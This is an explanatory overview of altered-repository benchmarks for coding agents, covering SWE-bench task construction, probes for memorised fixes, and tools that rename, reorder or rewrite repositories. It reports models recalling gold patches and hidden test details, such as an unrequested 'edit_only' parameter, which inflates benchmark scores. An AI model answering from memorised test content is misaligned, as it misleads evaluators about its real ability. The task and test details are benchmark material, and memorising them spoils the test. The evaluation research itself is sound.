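# Altered-repository benchmarks for coding agents: memorised solutions and reasoning about code

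## How coding agents are tested on real repositories, and the argument from a falling score

Altered-repository benchmarks test AI systems that repair software. Researchers take a real software project, change its names, its layout or the way its code is written without changing what the program does, and compare how often an AI system can fix the project's bugs before and after the change. They do this because the field's standard tests come from popular public projects whose code, bug reports and fixes have been online for years. The models under test have probably trained on this material, so a high score may come partly from memory. When the score falls on the altered copy, researchers often infer that the system was relying on memory, but that inference depends on several assumptions.

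### Coding agents and scaffolds

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to search, read, edit and execute code in a repository (the folder that holds a software project and the history of its changes). At each step, the model returns a command as text, such as a search for a word across all files. A separate program executes the command and passes the output back to the model as text, and the model returns the next command. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a step limit.

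The scaffold, which Anthropic also calls an agent harness, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and step limits. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line. The SWE-bench team, which maintains the best-known benchmark of this kind, uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms. The SWE-agent scaffold is more elaborate, with a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors and its own search tool.

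The scaffold makes a large difference to the score. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, so comparisons between original and altered repositories have to keep the scaffold fixed.

### One task, step by step

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. The researchers selected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

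One of them, django__django-11099, is a very small task. Django is a framework for building websites, and it checks each new username against a pattern. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the check accepts a name ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` matches just before a final newline as well as at the very end of the text. Grosse suggested `\A` and `\Z` as stricter markers for the start and end.

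The agent starts with the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. The benchmark restores Django to the base commit, the snapshot of the code to which the developers later applied their change. The agent has no other clue to where the fix belongs, and the right place can be hard to find because the average repository in the benchmark has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. Here the agent has to find `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, change the pattern in two places, and submit a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

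The benchmark then applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs two sets of tests. The agent doesn't see the list of tests in either set. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once a correct fix is in place. In the username task, the developers' fix changes only how the validator treats names that end in a newline, so a test of the validator can go from failing to passing only if it involves such a name. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, and are meant to catch a patch that fixes one thing but breaks another. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests per task.

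A second task shows what a hidden test can look like. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the function `kernS` crashed when a user gave it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces, calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression.

The gold patch is the change the project's developers made to fix the issue. In the username task, it replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines and leaves `^` alone, because the developer who took on the ticket found that `^` and `\A` do the same thing in this setting. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would submit a different patch that behaves identically, so both patches would get the same results on tests of behaviour. The agent therefore does not have to reproduce the gold patch, only match its behaviour. Gold patches across the benchmark average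 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files.

An agent resolves a task only if its patch passes all the required tests, and there is no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues describe a model that edited the correct function in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, but wrote it as if a certain setting were always on. The patch failed a test with the setting off, so the task counted as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of runs or tasks that are resolved. With 500 tasks and one run each, a single task accounts for 0.2 percentage points.

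### SWE-bench Verified and its place in training data

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library complains that an option called `copy` has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in the exact words that the library's developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI removed it if any of the three reported a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as possible and chose the others at random. OpenAI and the original researchers released the resulting 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

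The tasks in the set are less varied than their number suggests. All are in Python, and Brand and Denain found that nearly half come from Django and over 80% from five projects. They also found that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks within an hour. Even so, the set became the standard measure of progress for coding agents. When it appeared in August 2024, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks; Steel.dev's leaderboard now lists 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

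There are several reasons to think that models have trained on these tasks. Developers of language models rely heavily on public code, and Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) point out in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that GitHub repositories feature prominently in the training data of LLaMA, PaLM and Codex. The tasks are also old. The underlying collection dates from October 2023 and has not been updated since, and half of the issues in the Verified set are from 2020 or earlier. Anyone can also download the discussion around the code in open datasets of GitHub issues and pull requests.

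A model's training data can include the answer without including the benchmark or even the issue. Django's published source code contains the corrected username pattern, and so does any later copy of the project that kept the fix.

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks. In February 2026 it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or the wording of the issue for some tasks.

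### What an altered repository looks like

One way to avoid the problem is to collect held-out tasks, which are created after the model's release so that their fixes cannot have been in its training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, argue that such collections are still small and cover a limited range of issues. Altering the old repositories keeps the existing tasks, tests and years of published scores, and changes only what the agent sees.

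An invented example is enough to show the idea. Suppose a small public project has a function that reads dates:

```python
# datetools/parsing.py
def parse_date(text):
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(day), int(month))
```

A user reports that `parse_date("2024-03-05")` returns 3 May 2024 when it should return 5 March. The function's last line has the day and month in the wrong order, and the gold patch swaps them. A FAIL_TO_PASS test would check that date. A PASS_TO_PASS test might check 4 April, which the function returns correctly with or without the bug.

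Here is the same function after renaming:

```python
# harbor/intake.py
def load_mark(entry):
    crown, branch, leaf = entry.split("-")
    return date(int(crown), int(leaf), int(branch))
```

The bug described in the issue is now that `load_mark("2024-03-05")` returns 3 May 2024. The name `date` stays because it belongs to Python, not the project. Both versions run identically and give the same wrong answers, and the same swap fixes both. This kind of edit is called a behaviour-preserving change, which in practice means that every test has the same outcome as before.

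Renaming in a real project works on the same principle but has to stay consistent across thousands of files. Chen and colleagues, for example, rename Django's class `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, and can then replace `Query` with `Ledger` in every other name that contains it. Other alterations reorder or rewrite the code. A repository changed in any of these ways is an altered repository.

### The argument from a falling score

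In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified on the original repositories. It resolved 35.6% on copies that they had renamed, reordered and partly rewritten, with reworded issue texts. The drop is the resolve rate on the original repository minus the resolve rate on the altered one, which here is 11.2 percentage points, or 56 of 500 tasks. As a share of the original score, the loss is about 24%, so readers need to check whether a paper gives the loss in percentage points or as a share.

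Chen and colleagues reason that the issue, the execution environment and the tests have not changed, so a change in what the tasks mean cannot explain the fall. They conclude that strong scores on the benchmark come in part from familiarity with how these projects look. Written out in full, the inference from a falling score to memory needs five premises:

1. *Same task.* The altered version poses the same problem as the original. In the invented project both copies contain one bug, and it is the same bug. The premise would fail if the renaming had broken some other function along the way, or had made the issue text describe something that no longer happens.
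2. *Memory removed.* The alteration takes away what memory could use. An agent that has seen `parse_date` and its fix in training should find nothing in `load_mark` to bring that fix back.
3. *No added difficulty.* The altered version is no harder for a solver without memory. A programmer who had never seen either copy should do equally well on both, and should not lose time or make mistakes because `harbor` and `crown` are odd words to find in a program about dates.
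4. *No lost evidence.* The alteration removes nothing that a reasoner could properly use. This differs from the premise about difficulty in that it concerns help taken away, not obstacles put in. In the original function, the names `year`, `day` and `month` in the last line practically point at the mistake, and a reader needs no memory of the project to notice.
5. *More than noise.* The drop exceeds chance variation. An agent that attempts the same 500 tasks twice will usually not resolve the same number both times, so a small gap between two scores may mean nothing.

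From these it follows that the drop measures the agent's reliance on memory.

Chen and colleagues had human reviewers check 100 random tasks for each kind of alteration, and the reviewers confirmed that both versions posed the same problem and gave equivalent information. When an alteration changed the code itself, the researchers also ran the tests to make sure that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. They tried the method on held-out tasks to see whether it made them harder, and tested the drops in score for statistical significance.

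If a premise of this argument is false, the drop in score can overstate or understate the part that memory played. It will overstate it if the altered copy is harder or has lost useful evidence, because even an agent with no memory of the project will then score lower. If the agent can still recognise the project under its new names, the drop will understate the role of memory. Both errors can occur in one experiment, and we cannot tell them apart from the size of the drop alone.

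## What it means for a solution to be memorised

A model can take several things from its training data that people might call memory, and not all of them make a high score misleading. This complicates the argument that a drop in score on an altered repository measures reliance on memory.

Task memory is recall of one particular issue and its fix. An agent with task memory of the Django username issue writes `\Z` because the model saw that patch in training. Repository familiarity is knowledge of a project's names, layout and conventions, without recall of the particular fix. An agent with this familiarity goes straight to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` because it knows Django keeps its username rules there. General programming skill comes from many projects and isn't specific to any one of them. In this task, it includes knowing how `$` behaves in a Python regular expression.

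Any mixture of these can solve the task and earn the same score, but they differ in how useful they are for other work. Task memory doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Familiarity with Django helps with next year's Django bugs but not with a company's private code, while general skill helps with both. Someone choosing an agent to work on Django therefore has reason to discount only task memory, and a company with private code has reason to discount familiarity as well.

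### A working definition of reasoning

Researchers usually contrast memory with reasoning, and a simple test can tell them apart. An agent reasoned about the code if it would have changed its patch correctly had the code been different, but not if it would have submitted the same patch regardless.

The invented date function from the previous section can serve as an example. Here is another version of it:

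```python
def parse_date(text):
    year, day, month = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

This version gives the same wrong answers as the original, so the user's complaint would be the same, but the mistake is now in the line that splits the text. An agent that had memorised the original fix would write the last line with the month before the day. That line already has the month first, so the patch would change nothing and the bug would remain. An agent that read the code would correct the line that splits the text. The renamed copy, `load_mark`, is a weaker test because the remembered swap still works there once the agent has matched the old names to the new ones.

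Some cases are harder to classify because they involve both familiarity and reasoning. A Django maintainer who reads the username issue might open `validators.py` without searching, because she knows the bug must be there. She finds the file through familiarity, but she then reads the pattern, and she would write a different fix if Django checked usernames in some other way. By the definition, she reasons about the edit, though hardly at all about the location. In a copy with every name changed, she would need longer and might fail under a step limit, but it would be odd to conclude from this that her success on the original was only recall.

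A solution is hard to classify as memorised or not when the model recalls the fix and then checks it against the code and the tests. If the code had been different, the check would have failed and the model would have dropped the recalled patch. But it might not have been able to write a correct one, since checking a fix is often easier than finding one. The check protects the model against bad recall, but its success is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar bug.

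Anthropic describes a real case in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On one SWE-bench problem, the model derived, built and tested a solution, and only then seemed to "recall" the original patch. Its submission contained the exact helper functions the developers had written. The submission looks memorised, but the model may not have needed memory to solve the problem.

The reverse happened with django__django-14725, where the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the remark that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model then implemented it. The model had apparently learned the contents of Django's release notes, which are less specific than the patch but more specific than the project's layout. It could not have found the name by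 reasoning about the code, except by a lucky guess.

### Naming the file from the issue alone

Several groups have tested directly what models remember. Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, with no access to the repository, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 69% on 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench, 59% on 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 55% on 245 issues from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and pandas. (The paper's text puts the ceiling for outside projects at 53%, but its chart has Claude 4 Opus at 56%.)

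Some issues mention a file path or an import statement, which makes the question easy. When those issues were excluded, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the outside projects.

The 76% alone doesn't establish task memory. The title of the username issue contains the word `UsernameValidator`, and anyone who knows how Django arranges its files could guess the rest. The comparisons are more informative. If familiarity with the twelve SWE-bench projects explained the high scores, models should also do better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from outside projects. But o3 was only four points better on them, and four of the ten models were worse. This suggests that the models memorised the older tasks themselves. Still, part of the lead on Verified may come from OpenAI's reviewers removing vaguely worded issues, since a clear issue makes the file easier to guess.

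Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, and added a condition in which the model also received a list of every file path in the repository. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from five BeetleBox projects, including Ansible and LangChain, and with two batches from SWE-rebench, which its maintainers keep updating. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5.

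| Task set | Issue only: at least one right file | Issue only: all files | With file list: at least one right file | With file list: all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 65% | 83.6% | 76% |
| BeetleBox | 43% | 12.2% | 68.6% | 21% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 17.4% | 87.2% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% | 12% | 74% | 28% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues rely most on the "all files" results, where the model, given only the issue, did over five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. They argue that the issue text alone is too little to work from, so success suggests that the model has seen the task. This argument is too strong, because the model named at least one right file for a third or more of the issues in every other set, so the text is often enough for a good guess. The "all files" measure is also harder to meet when a fix touches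 several files. On Verified, the scores on the two measures are close, which suggests that most fixes there involve a single file.

The columns with the file list matter more for agents, because an agent can always list the files. With the list, Claude 3.5 found at least one right file slightly more often on the January 2025 issues than on Verified, and Claude 3.7 scored less than a point lower on the January issues than on Verified. Both models still did worse on BeetleBox and on the September batch. But the January result suggests that memory can give a model a large advantage when it doesn't have the file list and almost none when it does.

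### Reproducing the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the code of a fix. They deleted every function that the gold patch changes from a file, then gave eight models the rest of the file, the issue text and the names of the missing functions, and asked them to write those functions in full. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also occurred in the developers' fixed version (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or a symbol). Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on Verified, at 34.9%. Its overlap was 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects.

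This probe and the file-naming probe seem to measure different things. The model o3-mini named a correct file for 68% of the Verified tasks, but its overlap was only 3.6%.

As Liang and colleagues concede, any correct solution shares some text with the original, so overlap is a noisy sign of memory. A fix also often changes only a few lines of a function, so a model that had memorised the old, buggy function would score almost as well as one that had memorised the fix. The researchers therefore made a more telling measurement by also comparing the answers with the buggy versions. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed code than to the buggy code, but only by a few percentage points, and for OpenAI's models the difference was generally under two points. On the newer issues, all but two models' answers were closer to the buggy code. These results are some evidence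 that the models remembered the fixes, but most of the overlap is with code that existed before the fixes.

In another experiment, the models saw only the lines just before each change, with no description of a bug, and had to continue the code. Liang and colleagues counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly as in the gold patch. This happened for 11.7% of tasks with o3-mini and 31.6% with Claude 4 Opus. Short changes are easier to match by chance, and the researchers ran this experiment only on Verified, so there is no baseline for how often chance matches occur. A match could also come from a later release of the project, but the model would still have the answer in that case.

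In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tried to get models to reveal the fixes in conversation. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, adapting its questions to their answers. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer added. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and the tests and could have given the answer away, so OpenAI used another judge to check for leaks and had people review the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected.

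The examples are not equally strong:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the username task. It gave a close paraphrase of the issue and a patch with both corrected lines, the right file and the right line numbers. This is plainly task memory.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost word for word. But the gold patch deletes those lines. They are in the repository that every agent receives, so quoting them is recall of the project's source code more than of a fix.
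- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue title and produced the condition that Django's developers had added to a login function. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition two lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under other field names. With that patch, a site where people log in by email address could turn away valid users.

OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from other projects. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

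Chen and colleagues instead had human experts divide each Verified issue into pieces, from the most general to the most specific, and reveal them to a model round by round. The model began with the task identifier and a few pieces, and had no access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model had produced anything specific to the task that the prompt had not yet revealed. They recorded whether this was a file or symbol name, the logic of the repair, or details of the patch or tests.

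Every model tested gave evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test details on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence that the models remembered the tasks, because the 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have worked out from the issue and a general knowledge of the project. There was no comparison on held-out tasks, so we don't know how often the experts would have credited a model with recalling something it had never seen.

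### Answering from memory and from the code

A model's knowledge of a project matters less if the model can get the same information by reading the repository. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared prior knowledge with reading directly in *Code-QA-Bench*, although they used questions about code instead of bugs to fix. They wrote 528 questions about ten of the SWE-bench projects, such as where a function gets called and what happens to its output. A reader can answer all of them from the code alone. Four models answered each question under three conditions: with no repository, with a repository stripped of comments and documentation, and with the full repository. A fifth model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity on a combined scale from 0 to 1.

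On the 528 code questions, the average was 0.500 with no repository, 0.857 with the bare code and 0.864 with the documentation as well. On another 100 questions, which Zhang and colleagues based on the documentation, the averages were 0.629, 0.860 and 0.931. Their headline gain from reading code, 0.23, comes from this smaller set. The gain on the code questions was larger, about 0.36.

Models can earn marks through general knowledge and plausible guesses as well as memory, so a score of 0.5 without any repository may overstate how much a model has memorised. On the documentation questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a repository scored 3.54 out of 5 for specificity but only 2.43 for accuracy. It was better at naming particular files and functions than at getting them right.

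Comparing the two models is more useful for judging whether they rely on memory. On the code questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.560 from memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.442. When they could read the code, they scored 0.891 and 0.892 respectively. Claude's better memory gave it no visible advantage there, even though Claude had also written the reference answers. But a small advantage could be hard to see because both scores are near the top of the scale. The bare code also kept its original names, so a model could still use what it knew about them.

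### Looking for memory in submitted patches

The probes so far test the model outside its normal work. Another approach is to check whether the patches that agents submit resemble the originals too closely.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely successful patches match the reference patch when the task is restructuring code or writing tests rather than fixing bugs. The score is the number of added lines the two patches share, divided by the number of distinct added lines in the two together. For test writing, the average was between 0.08 and 0.11. For restructuring, it was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4.

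Raghavendra and colleagues understate the overlap when they conclude that the agents share a third to half of their added lines with the reference and write the rest independently. If two patches are equally long, a value of 0.51 means that they share about two thirds of their lines. But two people who restructure the same code would also produce many of the same lines, especially as most of these tasks specify the new code's interface. The test-writing result is stronger evidence against copying, because there are many ways to write a test and the agents mostly chose different ones from the developers.

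The result shows that agents can pass demanding tasks without reproducing the original solution. It doesn't rule out memorised solutions on SWE-bench Verified, because the SWE Atlas tasks have newly written descriptions and use projects with copyleft licences. The researchers expected those licences to keep the projects out of most commercial training data.

When evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for memorised solutions. A Claude model compared every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the agent had memorised the solution. Anthropic told the Claude model to look for signs such as distinctive comments and to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked suspicious, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them. At Anthropic's reference setting, the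 screen removed 8–15% of the problems in each benchmark.

Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also led by 24.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 9.5 on a version with nine programming languages. Excluding the suspicious problems narrowed its lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. The older models did worse on the removed problems than on the rest, while Mythos Preview did about equally well on both, which Anthropic acknowledges is consistent with its having memorised some of the harder ones.

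A model can keep its lead after the screen even if memorisation raised its score. If two models have both learned where the Django bugs are, both scores are too high, but the gap between them may not change. The screen would also miss an agent that remembered the file and the idea of the fix but wrote its own code. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5% on Verified for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5, and it referred readers back to the Mythos Preview screen for memorisation.

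### Why recall does not establish use

A probe checks whether a model can say what the developers did, but an agent working on a task only has to pass the tests. Remembering the developers' solution raises its score only on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

The username task illustrates the difference. Gemini's recall of it was the most complete in OpenAI's audit, but an agent hardly needs memory to solve it. Grosse's issue names the validator and suggests `\Z`, so an agent can search for the class and make the change. GPT-5.2's recall of the login fix could even have been harmful, because an agent that submitted the remembered patch without reading the function would have put the condition in the wrong place.

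A model's use of a memorised solution is easier to establish when the code and the issue don't contain the answer. OpenAI reviewed 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and judged that about 82 (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One task's hidden test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

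An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6% on Verified. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least around 60 of them. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a programmer who knows a project's habits might well choose the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic. But reasoning about the code is unlikely to account for all of the passes, and we can't tell from the score whether the agent remembered the fix or just knew the project well.

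A model that fails to recite a patch may still have learned enough from it to open the right file first or try the right approach. Recall probes can miss this influence because it may appear only when the agent is working on the task. Detecting it requires changing what the agent sees and checking whether its work changes.

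## How a repository is altered without changing what it does

A drop in score can be evidence of memorisation only if the altered copy poses the same task as the original. The program must still run, the issue must describe behaviour that still occurs in the altered copy, and the tests must use the names used in that copy.

### What counts as the same behaviour

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a change as behaviour-preserving if, on every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same exception, and have the same visible effects, such as the files they write. If one program halts, the other must halt too. The definition ignores readability, so two copies can be equivalent even when one is much harder to follow.

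Some programs can behave in several ways on the same input, for example when parts of them run at the same time. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) therefore compares the sets of possible behaviours of the original and altered programs, and its strictest standard requires the two sets to be identical. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) gives a computer-checked proof that a tool for renaming global variables in C meets this standard.

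The tools that alter repositories for coding agents do not come with such proofs, and no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Researchers, including Mahmud and colleagues, therefore accept an altered repository if it gives the same outcome as the original on every test.

Renaming complicates this. Taken literally, the strict definition forbids renaming any function that outside code can call. In the invented date project, a program that imports `parse_date` would crash on the copy where the function is called `load_mark`, and so would the project's own tests. What researchers need is that each test on the original has the same outcome as the renamed test on the renamed copy. If *r* replaces the old names with the new ones, then for every test *t* of the program *P*:

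outcome(*P*, *t*) = outcome(*r*(*P*), *r*(*t*))

A renaming tool can meet this condition by renaming the tests along with the code, or by keeping the original files and showing the agent new names.

### The acceptance rule

After reordering or rewriting code, Chen and colleagues keep the altered repository only if all the PASS_TO_PASS tests still pass and all the FAIL_TO_PASS tests still fail. In the date project, this means the test for 4 April must still pass and the test for 5 March must still fail.

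The rule is weaker on the bug than on the rest of the program, because a test can fail for many reasons. Suppose a faulty rewrite changed the last line of `parse_date` to this:

```python
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(month))
```

The function still returns the right date for 4 April and the wrong one for 5 March, so the copy passes the rule. But `parse_date("2024-03-05")` now returns 3 March instead of the 3 May reported in the issue, and swapping the last two arguments no longer fixes the bug.

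A rewrite could also leave the bug intact and add a second fault that only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests reach. An agent that correctly fixed the reported bug would then fail the task, which would add to the drop that researchers attribute to memory. To catch both kinds of fault, one can apply the equivalent of the gold patch to the altered copy and check that the FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass. The acceptance rule doesn't include this step.

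### Renaming through a translation layer

Chen and colleagues' tool, SchrodingerRepo, does its renaming without changing the files on disk. A program between the agent and the repository translates everything that passes between them.

The tool prepares the new names in advance:

1. It parses the code and collects the names of classes, functions, module-level variables and imports.
2. It discards names that belong to Python or to outside libraries, since changing those would break the program.
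3. It splits each remaining name into words, so that `QuerySet` becomes *Query* and *Set*.
4. It assigns each word a replacement, which depends on a random seed. *Query* becomes *Ledger* and *Set* becomes *Suite* wherever they occur.
5. It rebuilds the names in their original style, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and a constant in capitals stays in capitals. File paths and module names change in the same way.

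Suppose the agent then searches for the class with `grep -rn "class LedgerSuite" .`. The translator leaves the command `grep` alone but changes the search term to `class QuerySet`. The search runs on the real Django code, and the translator replaces the real names in the results with the new ones before the agent sees them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the file `django/db/models/base.py` appears as `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/anchor.py`.

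In the same example, the text `get_%s_display` becomes `render_%s_label`. Django uses it as a template for method names and fills in the middle while the program runs, so the full names may appear nowhere in its source code. A tool that renames only whole names would miss them, but word-by-word replacement can change them.

During each run, the translator keeps a record of the replacements it has shown to the agent, and it uses only those when it translates commands back. This reduces the risk that it changes an ordinary word in the agent's own code that happens to be on the full list of replacements.

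The researchers make three versions of each task, each with a different seed, and average the results. Generating new names for each evaluation also makes it harder for future models to memorise the altered copy, which could happen if everyone used the same one.

At the end, the tool compares the final files with the originals and submits the differences. If it has also reordered or rewritten code, it submits those changes along with the agent's fix. The hidden tests therefore run on the altered code, and any fault in the alteration can count against the agent.

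### Renaming the files themselves

Drăgoi (2026) built CodeCocoon for *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* to rename classes, methods and variables in Java projects. The tool uses the code analysis in IntelliJ, a popular Java editor, to find every use of a name across the project.

Many names cannot change because something outside the Java code refers to them. CodeCocoon does not rename classes that appear in non-Java files or classes that a framework manages, such as those Spring uses to answer web requests. It also keeps the names of fields that correspond to database columns, methods that Java itself relies on (such as `toString`), and public methods that nothing in the project calls, because other programs may call them.

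For all remaining names, GPT-5 mini suggests a list of alternatives similar in meaning to the original. The tool tries them in order until one doesn't clash with an existing name. It renames about 900 items per task and fails to rename a few percent. The new names are closer in meaning to the originals than SchrodingerRepo's, where *Ledger* has little to do with *Query*.

The hidden tests must use the same new names, although the agent must not see them. CodeCocoon manages this in two passes:

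- In the first pass, it renames the repository as it was before the fix and saves every replacement in a file.
- In the second pass, it starts again from the original repository, adds the hidden tests, and renames everything according to the saved file, without asking the model for new suggestions.

The difference between the two results is the hidden tests, rewritten with the new names. This works only if the developers' test changes are confined to test files, which Drăgoi says is true of the tasks used.

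GPT-5 mini also updates the issue text, with instructions to replace only the names on the list. To save money, Drăgoi applied the renaming only to the files in the gold patch and neighbouring files up to two steps away. The agent can therefore still come across original code elsewhere and recognise the project.

### Reordering definitions

Moving functions around within a file may disrupt a model's memory of the text. In Python, though, some functions have to come before others. Here is a longer version of the invented date file:

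```python
def logged(func):
    print("loaded", func.__name__)
    return func

def this_year():
    return 2024

@logged
def parse_date(text):
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(day), int(month))

def parse_day(text, year=this_year()):
    return parse_date(f"{year}-{text}")
```

Python runs the file from top to bottom. Because of the line `@logged`, Python passes `parse_date` to `logged` as soon as it has read the definition, so `logged` must already exist. Python also works out the default value `this_year()` when it reads the definition of `parse_day`. The body of `parse_day` runs only when someone calls the function, so `parse_date` can come later in the file even though `parse_day` uses it.

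SchrodingerRepo records these constraints in a dependency graph, with an arrow from each function to any that must come after it. This file has two arrows, from `logged` to `parse_date` and from `this_year` to `parse_day`. Four functions can be arranged in 24 orders. The first arrow rules out half of these, and the second rules out half of the remainder, leaving six.

A random topological sort picks one of the valid orders. At each step, it chooses at random among the functions whose prerequisites are already in place:

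1. `logged` and `this_year` are available. Say it picks `this_year`.
2. `parse_day` is now available as well as `logged`. Say it picks `parse_day`.
3. Only `logged` is available, because `parse_date` has to wait for it.
4. `parse_date` comes last.

The new file works as before. If `parse_date` had come first, Python would have stopped with an error at `@logged`, and no other program could have imported the file.

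The real tool also accounts for type annotations and class inheritance. It leaves statements other than definitions in place and never moves a function past one. Chen and colleagues reorder only the files that the gold patch changes, because reordering whole repositories would take too many resources.

The graph covers only the names that Python needs while it reads the file. If `parse_day` also had `@logged` above it, reordering could swap the two "loaded" messages. By the strict definition this is a change in behaviour, but only a test that checks message order would catch it.

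Java methods can appear in any order within a class, so CodeCocoon needs no such graph. It tries ten random orders and keeps the one that moves the methods furthest in total. Reversing four methods, for example, moves them by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, for a total of 8.

### Rewriting local code

SchrodingerRepo uses a language model to rewrite the code that the gold patch touches. The model must express the same logic in a substantially different form without fixing the bug, and a rewrite is kept only if it meets the acceptance rule. The rewrites can vary widely, but the model may make subtle mistakes.

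Mahmud and colleagues use 14 fixed transformations instead. Three of them could change this function:

```python
def check_day(day):
    if day >= 1 and day <= 31:
        return "valid"
    else:
        return "invalid"
```

into this one:

```python
def check_day(day):
    label = "2024-03-05"
    if 1 <= day:
        if 31 >= day:
            return "valid"
        else:
            return "invalid"
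    else:
        return "invalid"
```

One transformation turned the comparisons around, and another split the condition into two nested conditions, each with its own copy of the `else` branch. The third added an unused variable whose value comes from the issue text, so an agent that searches the repository for `2024-03-05` will also find this irrelevant function. The program behaves as before, but the bug may be harder to find, so the premise that the alteration adds no difficulty may not hold.

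Each transformation comes with conditions under which the tool leaves the code alone. The table shows some of them.

| Transformation | Effect on the code | When the tool skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative Operand Permuter | `a + b` becomes `b + a` | It can't establish that both values are of types for which order doesn't matter |
| For Loop Rewriting | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop that fetches each item explicitly | The project has given its own meaning to a built-in name that the new loop needs |
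| Local Variable Renamer | A variable inside a function gets a synonym or a random five-letter name | The variable is a parameter, for example, or receives a value more than once |
| Dead Method Injection | A class gains a method that does nothing, with a name from the issue | The class restricts or inspects its own contents |

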